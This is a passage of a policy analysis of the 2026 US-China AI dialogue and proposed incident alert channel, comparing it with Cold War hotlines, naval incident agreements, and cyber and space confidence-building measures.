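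The two governments started again under President Trump. During his visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, the United States proposed an incident channel when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes it as a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American controls on chip exports, and that a day later Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposal.

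虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, recounts a near miss that CNN had reported two days before that meeting. In the spring, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment.

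This case is much closer than Jiang's to the accidents discussed at the 2023 workshop, because people nearly acted on a machine's mistake. It also shows a limit of hotlines, since an American officer could have called Beijing to ask about the cargo, but only after beginning to doubt the report. If the boarding had gone ahead, a call could at least have explained it.

The commentary treats the near miss as the reason for the channel because the New York talks came so soon after CNN's report. The timing alone is weak evidence, since Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI. The commentary itself notes that neither government had connected the two events.

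### The September agreement

Both governments published the results of Xi's visit on 25 and 26 September, the United States in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their passages on AI are almost identical, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They provide for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and for "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

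The most visible difference is the name of the technology. The American text refers to "super intelligence" (SI), which is the Trump administration's official term for AI and does not mean AI beyond human ability. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The texts also differ slightly on timing. According to the White House, the two countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by" November 2026. According to the Chinese text, they had agreed to establish it and would hold the next exchange "in" November.

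In both versions, the governments agreed to establish the channel, so in September it was still a plan. But Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it had begun to operate. Later reports make that unlikely. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described the two governments as still developing it.

The Chinese text also commits the two militaries to concluding a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This could matter as much as the AI channel, because Jiang wanted a military line and the Treasury had led the American side of the AI talks. The militaries' working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), the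 group discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention AI.

The United States was careful to limit what it had agreed to. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The channel respects that limit because it requires no international body and restricts nobody's models.

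### November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said that the two countries had launched the new dialogue, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The alert channel under development would cover serious incidents involving either country's models. EconoTimes also reported that the governments planned to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models.

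If that exchange goes ahead, it will resemble the 2023 workshop's proposal for sharing evaluations, and it might be easier to carry out than the hotline. Bucknall and colleagues considered shared protocols much safer than joint testing. Advice on how to test a model could be closer in risk to either one, depending on how much each country reveals about how to get the best performance from a model.

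Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump still opposed global rules for AI, but Bessent announced an agreement on human involvement in military decisions. Its scope is uncertain because his descriptions varied. Lawder and Chiacu reported that he first said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then referred to "major military actions", and later to the launch of a major military operation. The first version would cover an AI system that picks a single target or blocks an intrusion, but the others might not. Jiang had warned about this kind of loose wording. All three versions are broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

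It is unclear whether the AI exchange due in November took place. According to the Chinese commentary on the September talks, it was expected to be held in Shenzhen. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* still described it as forthcoming. Lawder and Chiacu's report on Bessent's remarks three days later does not mention a session, but officials could have met without Bessent mentioning it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

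### What the two sides have not settled

The most basic gap is the lack of a clear threshold for an alert. The American proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security, but the White House text does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The Chinese commentary also raises the political problem of who decides that a threat is serious. Beijing wants equal treatment and would resist a definition that Washington could apply alone.

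A narrow threshold would also miss important cases. The mistaken report about the cargo ship became a security incident only when American forces began to act on it, and by then there was little time to warn anyone. A broad threshold would require each government to report embarrassing failures to its main rival, including some the rival might never have noticed.

According to EconoTimes, public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Choosing who staffs it is harder because the two governments are organised differently. China handles AI through the arms control department of its Foreign Ministry, which also deals with nuclear weapons and missiles. The United States has no equivalent office and divides the work among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. A Treasury official who received an alert about a military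 system would have to find someone who could interpret it, and in Jiang's scenario there may be only minutes to do so.

Neither text's passage on AI requires a reply. Lonergan notes that the arrangements cannot be enforced or verified, and classes them as confidence-building measures, not arms control. A voluntary channel can still work if both sides find it useful, but that makes their past behaviour on the telephone more important.

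### Would Beijing answer?

The main objection to a hotline is that the United States and China already have one for military crises, and China did not answer American calls during the balloon crisis of February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes this to how the Chinese system works. Junior officers have little freedom to act on their own, and nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response. Freeman wrote in January 2026, in an article that Baptista and Chen quote, that this may take days or longer.

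If Freeman is right, a better telephone would not help, because the delay comes from how the leadership makes decisions. In an AI incident, the leadership would have less time than it had with the balloon, and the facts would be more confusing.

Among those who still want a hotline, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking. Officials who already know each other and have used a channel for minor matters may be quicker to use it in a crisis. This is plausible, but routine contact would not by itself give a Chinese duty officer permission to speak.

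Another reply is that talks are useful even if nobody answers in an emergency. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argued that AI safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it could also make Beijing more cautious about what it shares. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* saw value in the working groups set up at the September summit, which could keep disputes from escalating.

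In the balloon crisis, a Chinese craft had caused the trouble and the Americans wanted an explanation. In Jiang's scenario, the country whose system misbehaved makes the call. The channel would therefore be more reliable for American accidents than for Chinese ones. After an American accident, Beijing would only have to read Washington's warning, but after a Chinese one it would have to start the conversation, which Freeman's account suggests it would do slowly.

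Beijing could reduce this problem by approving a few messages in advance. "Under investigation" would be a good one because it commits the leadership to nothing, and a duty officer could send it while senior officials decided what to say next. The two militaries could include a rule allowing this in their planned memorandum and practise it in a table-top exercise.

Some evidence also suggests that the relationship has become more resilient since 2023. On 8 September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, and China still took part in the New York talks. In November, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. But these were scheduled talks during familiar disputes. The balloon crisis tested whether officials would talk during an unexpected and humiliating dispute, and the AI channel has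 not yet faced a comparable test.

### Is there a link to the 2023 workshop?

Neither government's passage on AI mentions the 2023 proceedings, and neither does the Reuters report on Sisson and Jiang. Their dialogue began almost four years before the proceedings appeared, so their proposals could have arisen without the workshop.

The closest link to the workshop is OpenAI, which co-organised it. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, told CCTV that "we" had discussed whether the two countries could set up something like a "red phone", the popular name for the line between Washington and Moscow. An OpenAI executive also called communication between the countries a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*). These remarks show that the company supported the idea in 2026, but not that it suggested the channel to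 either government or that Lehane had the workshop's version in mind.

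## How well do Cold War precedents carry over to AI?

Lehane's "red phone" is a Cold War image, and much of the case for CBMs on AI rests on what the United States and the Soviet Union achieved between 1963 and 1990. Ashford (2021), in *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals*, considers that history an imperfect but useful analogy. She points out that the first measures were small and came after the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

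| Agreement | Parties | What they agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union | Keep a direct telegraph and radio link between leaders for military crises |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Restrict risky naval conduct in international waters and give notice of exercises |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | 35 states | Voluntarily exchange information, announce major military activities and invite observers |
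| Stockholm Document, 1986 | States of the Helsinki process | Give advance notice, accept some limits on troop numbers and allow verification |
| Vienna Document, 1990 | States of the Helsinki process | Exchange military information every year and accept on-site inspections |

Puscas traces the term "confidence-building measure" (CBM) in diplomacy to the Helsinki Final Act, though states had reassured one another in similar ways for centuries. The European measures then became stricter. The 1999 version of the Vienna Document restricted how often states could hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops. CBMs can therefore include inspections and limits, but the Helsinki states began without either.

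### Did the measures work?

Washington and Moscow used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) puts the number of uses in the dozens. In 1983 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called the line "invaluable in major crises". This is testimony from a user, and nobody can know how those crises would have gone without the hotline.

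The hotline played no part in one of the most dangerous moments of 1983. In September, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and prevented a crisis by judging the report a false alarm. Fujimoto and Benz recount that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles.

The evidence is better for the Incidents at Sea agreement, because navies can count collisions. According to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions between the US and Soviet navies, but did not end them. Soviet warships were still "shouldering" American ships in the 1980s.

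The European documents are harder to judge because of their timing. States signed the Helsinki Final Act during the détente of the 1970s, and it didn't prevent the renewed hostility that followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The Stockholm Document came a year after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and the Vienna Document a year after the Berlin Wall opened. The most demanding measures thus followed a political thaw, so they can hardly have started it, though they may have helped it last. The hotline is an exception, since the two governments agreed on it eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

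CBMs do little against a state that wants a confrontation. In February 2022 Ukraine invoked the Vienna Document to ask Russia about the troops near its border. Russia did not answer and invaded that month. India and China had several agreements to reduce tension on their border, but their troops fought deadly clashes there from 2020. CNAS suggests that these agreements may still have saved lives, because the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms. It also warns that a broken CBM can make a crisis worse if the other side treats the violation as a reason to escalate.

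### Lonergan's argument

In November 2026 Lonergan applied this history to the US-China agreement on AI. She argued that the dialogue and the incident channel would not restrain AI development in either country or shift the balance of AI power between them, and that they included no means of enforcement or verification. She therefore judged them as CBMs, not as arms control. By that standard, the channel could succeed by making accidental escalation less likely, even without slowing AI development in either country.

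Lonergan thinks the United States and China face the same trade-off. Both governments see AI as central to their rivalry. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and AI has a central place in China's latest five-year plan. AI could also give both countries military advantages in intelligence analysis, targeting and command. But both governments worry about its role in nuclear decisions, and China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Lonergan thinks the risks grow as both countries build AI into their forces and decision-making, even if neither gives machines full control of nuclear weapons.

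The US and Chinese governments' fears about AI only partly overlap. Lonergan notes that China also sees AI as a danger to the regime and the Communist Party. Beijing might therefore want to report as an "incident" something that Washington regards as ordinary political speech. She concludes that the Cold War offers some guidance on the prospects for confidence-building measures, but that today's rivalry and the nature of AI create new difficulties and opportunities.

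### Objections that apply mainly to arms control

Lonergan's distinction matters because many criticisms of the Cold War analogy concern verification, which arms control usually needs and a hotline does not. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, begins his warnings for AI with the American and Soviet dispute in early 1963 over on-site inspections for a comprehensive nuclear test ban. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They never closed the gap, but that June they agreed on the hotline, which needed no inspectors because each side could tell whether the other answered.

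Software makes inspection harder still. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons to tell banned Soviet SS-20s from permitted SS-25s, which looked the same. No comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI model will behave safely. Fujimoto and Benz expect verification of military AI to face the same problems that defeated efforts to verify the ban on biological weapons: many states and companies do the research, the skills are widespread, and most of the work also has civilian uses.

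Fujimoto and Benz also repeat three contrasts between nuclear weapons and AI that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew in 2023. Governments built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI. AI is digital, while nuclear weapons are physical and need large facilities. AI may also change substantially during a single negotiation, whereas nuclear weapons evolved over decades. The second contrast is only partial, because the most advanced models depend on large data centres, and Fujimoto and Benz want research on monitoring the computing power that militaries use for AI. But Shoker and colleagues doubted that controls on hardware would be enough, since algorithms improve and people can adapt openly available models.

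Because of these difficulties, Fujimoto and Benz favour CBMs for now, but they have not given up on arms control. They mainly argue that AI researchers should help develop the verification tools it would need.

Others differ on how much US-China talks on AI can achieve. Chris McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration and on AI policy towards China under Biden, considers a deal extremely unlikely today. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he argues that Washington can make one more likely later. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* rejects his goal of using the current dialogue to seek constraints on both countries' AI. The analyst Paul Triolo has a more modest idea, a crisis mechanism through which the two governments would define red lines for matters such as cyber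 operations and autonomous military escalation. The Brookings paper also considers this too ambitious for the next phase.

### Why "IAEA for AI" is a problematic analogy

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Shoker and colleagues call an "IAEA for AI" potentially problematic without explicitly saying why, but their proceedings give several grounds for doubt. Inspectors can measure and seal nuclear material because it is physical, but Shoker and colleagues write that software spreads easily and evades monitoring.

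The incentives also differ. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, but the data that workshop participants considered offering would give the United States or China little reason to accept inspections. Shoker and colleagues also thought intrusive monitoring could be politically impossible in the near term.

Another problem, which they do not raise, is that the IAEA does not inspect the nuclear powers' arsenals. An AI agency that copied it faithfully would not inspect the American and Chinese military systems most likely to cause a dangerous misunderstanding.

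This weakens CBMs that depend on a rival reporting truthfully, such as system cards for military models, but it is not a reason to reject a hotline or a table-top exercise.

### Objections that apply to CBMs too

An article in Lawfare points out that governments ran the Cold War measures, while private laboratories develop most frontier AI. A government may therefore not know about an incident that it has promised to report. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, replied in November 2026 that private involvement also helps, because companies have already published some of their standards and testing practices, and governments can refer to these in an agreement more easily than to classified programmes. This answer works for shared testing standards, but for an incident channel, each government would also need a domestic rule requiring companies to report incidents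 to it quickly.

**AI may act too fast, or for reasons nobody can explain.** Speed is the main problem in Jiang's scenario. Fujimoto and Benz cite the researcher Chris Meserole, who expects that a crisis would be exceedingly difficult to calm after an AI accident that looks like aggression. Rivals normally settle misunderstandings by exchanging evidence until they agree on what happened. A government that can't explain its model's behaviour, or promise that it won't happen again, can offer its rival little reassurance.

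The Cold War provides a partial answer. Another Lawfare article suggests the US-Soviet hotline and the two countries' 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents as models for AI. The agreement required each side to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war. Covering unexplained incidents is useful here because it allowed a government to give warning before it understood the cause.

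Freeman and McFarland add a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-based hotline that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. The original "red phone" was a telegraph, which gave each side time to read carefully before responding. A text hotline could also suit the Chinese system, in which junior officials avoid speaking to foreigners in real time. The hotline would not help if machines on both sides had already retaliated.

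**"Incident" has no agreed meaning for AI.** The 2023 workshop could not settle which AI behaviour should count as one, whereas a collision between ships is easy to identify. The naval precedent is also incomplete. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and eventually hit it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* notes that the fighter's manoeuvres would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

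The best reply is to define an incident by its effects, as the 1971 agreement did. It covered any event that risked nuclear war, whatever had gone wrong inside the weapon. Governments could start with AI-related events that might look like an attack and leave disputes about dangerous model abilities for later. CNAS expects CBMs that extend existing rules to be the most likely to succeed. Its proposals include applying US-China agreements on air and sea safety to uncrewed craft and creating a signal that shows when an operator has lost control of one.

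Doshi (2020) found that most US-China crisis mechanisms are substantially weaker than the Soviet-era ones they imitate. For example, the US-China naval and air agreements of 2014 and 2015 are less binding, detailed and effective than the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement. In their 2021 report for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre accepted that confidence-building measures are harder to adopt in today's different kind of competition, but they still thought the measures worth exploring.

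China's silence during the balloon crisis was part of a longer pattern. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days. After a mid-air collision in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. Freeman and McFarland write that Beijing often suspends contact during a crisis and negotiates new channels afterwards. Its leaders see such channels as "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage the United States to take risks near China. Chinese strategists see crises as chances to gain leverage, and the scholar Hu Bo argues that China can't be as open as a stronger rival.

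If that account is right, the problem is more than a lack of practice. But Chinese views vary. In *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, Zhou urges both governments to follow the US-Soviet example, including in AI. The military line has also worked at least once. In the autumn of 2020, Beijing feared an American attack before the presidential election. Unofficial contacts passed on China's concerns, and General Mark Milley used the line to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Beijing seems most willing to listen when it fears an imminent American attack, and an American AI system that appeared to be attacking China could create that fear.

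**More than two powers matter.** Shoker and colleagues warned that with three major military powers, one could exploit crisis communication between the other two. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that planning around only China and the United States leaves out American allies whose own actions could start a crisis. A bilateral channel would be of limited use if an ally's system caused the incident and Washington knew no more than Beijing. In the Helsinki process, 35 states agreed on confidence-building measures, but these dealt with troop movements that neighbours could observe. A practical compromise would be to begin with two governments and let others join later, since CNAS points out that bilateral measures are easier to negotiate and that other states may copy them.

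### The case for starting with nuclear weapons

Perry World House wants to avoid rebuilding Cold War arms control. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and in May a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document. The centre doubts that a model built for two superpowers can work for three nuclear peers. But concern about AI has created momentum for cooperation, which the centre proposes using to reduce nuclear risks through measures outside treaties. It particularly emphasises finding measures that Beijing would accept.

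Governments already find it relatively easy to reject letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons, though the centre notes that they have not formally renounced it. The centre argues that the military consequences of AI depend more on how organisations use the technology than on what any one model can do. It therefore answers the objection that AI changes too quickly by pointing to how slowly militaries absorb it. At that pace, the systems covered by an agreement would keep developing for years rather than months. This is plausible for a nuclear command system but less reassuring for general-purpose chatbots, which an analyst can use without any change in doctrine. The centre is only beginning its project, and its case so far is about where to look for agreements.

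### Cyberspace and outer space as models

Cyberspace resembles AI more closely than missiles or warships do. Outsiders can hardly observe a state's cyber capabilities, so Puscas describes self-reporting as the cornerstone of the UN's work on cyber security. States have created a global directory of contacts and recommended table-top exercises to practise using it. They also share how they classify incidents by scale and seriousness. In 2013 the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe lacked common terms, so they agreed to exchange national lists of terms, with a shared glossary as a later goal. Each of these steps would make an AI channel easier to use.

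But cyber CBMs have not overcome the political obstacles. In 2014 China suspended its participation in a cyber working group after the United States indicted Chinese hackers. Some technical experts also regard the multilateral measures as existing standards under a new name. Puscas reports no result from cyber CBMs as concrete as the reduction in naval collisions, so cyber CBMs are more useful as a guide to designing AI measures than as proof that CBMs work.

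Confidence-building measures for outer space are a useful precedent because they focus on behaviour. A UN expert group recommended in 2013 that states announce launches, risky manoeuvres and dangerous re-entries. An equivalent for AI might be advance notice of a military test that another country's sensors could mistake for an attack. States can check some of the space announcements because they can track many objects in orbit, but they can observe much less about software. Governments have also been slow to carry out the space measures because they wanted to protect national security. Companies with satellites to protect responded by developing their own good practice, which Puscas calls "unofficial CBMs", and AI companies could do the same.

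The record on biological weapons is more discouraging. States that have joined the ban are supposed to regularly submit forms on laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine plants. Many do not, and some submit forms with mistakes because their agencies fail to coordinate. Such mistakes can create the suspicion that the forms were meant to remove. Critics also complain that the forms' technical language becomes outdated as science advances, a problem that would be worse for AI.
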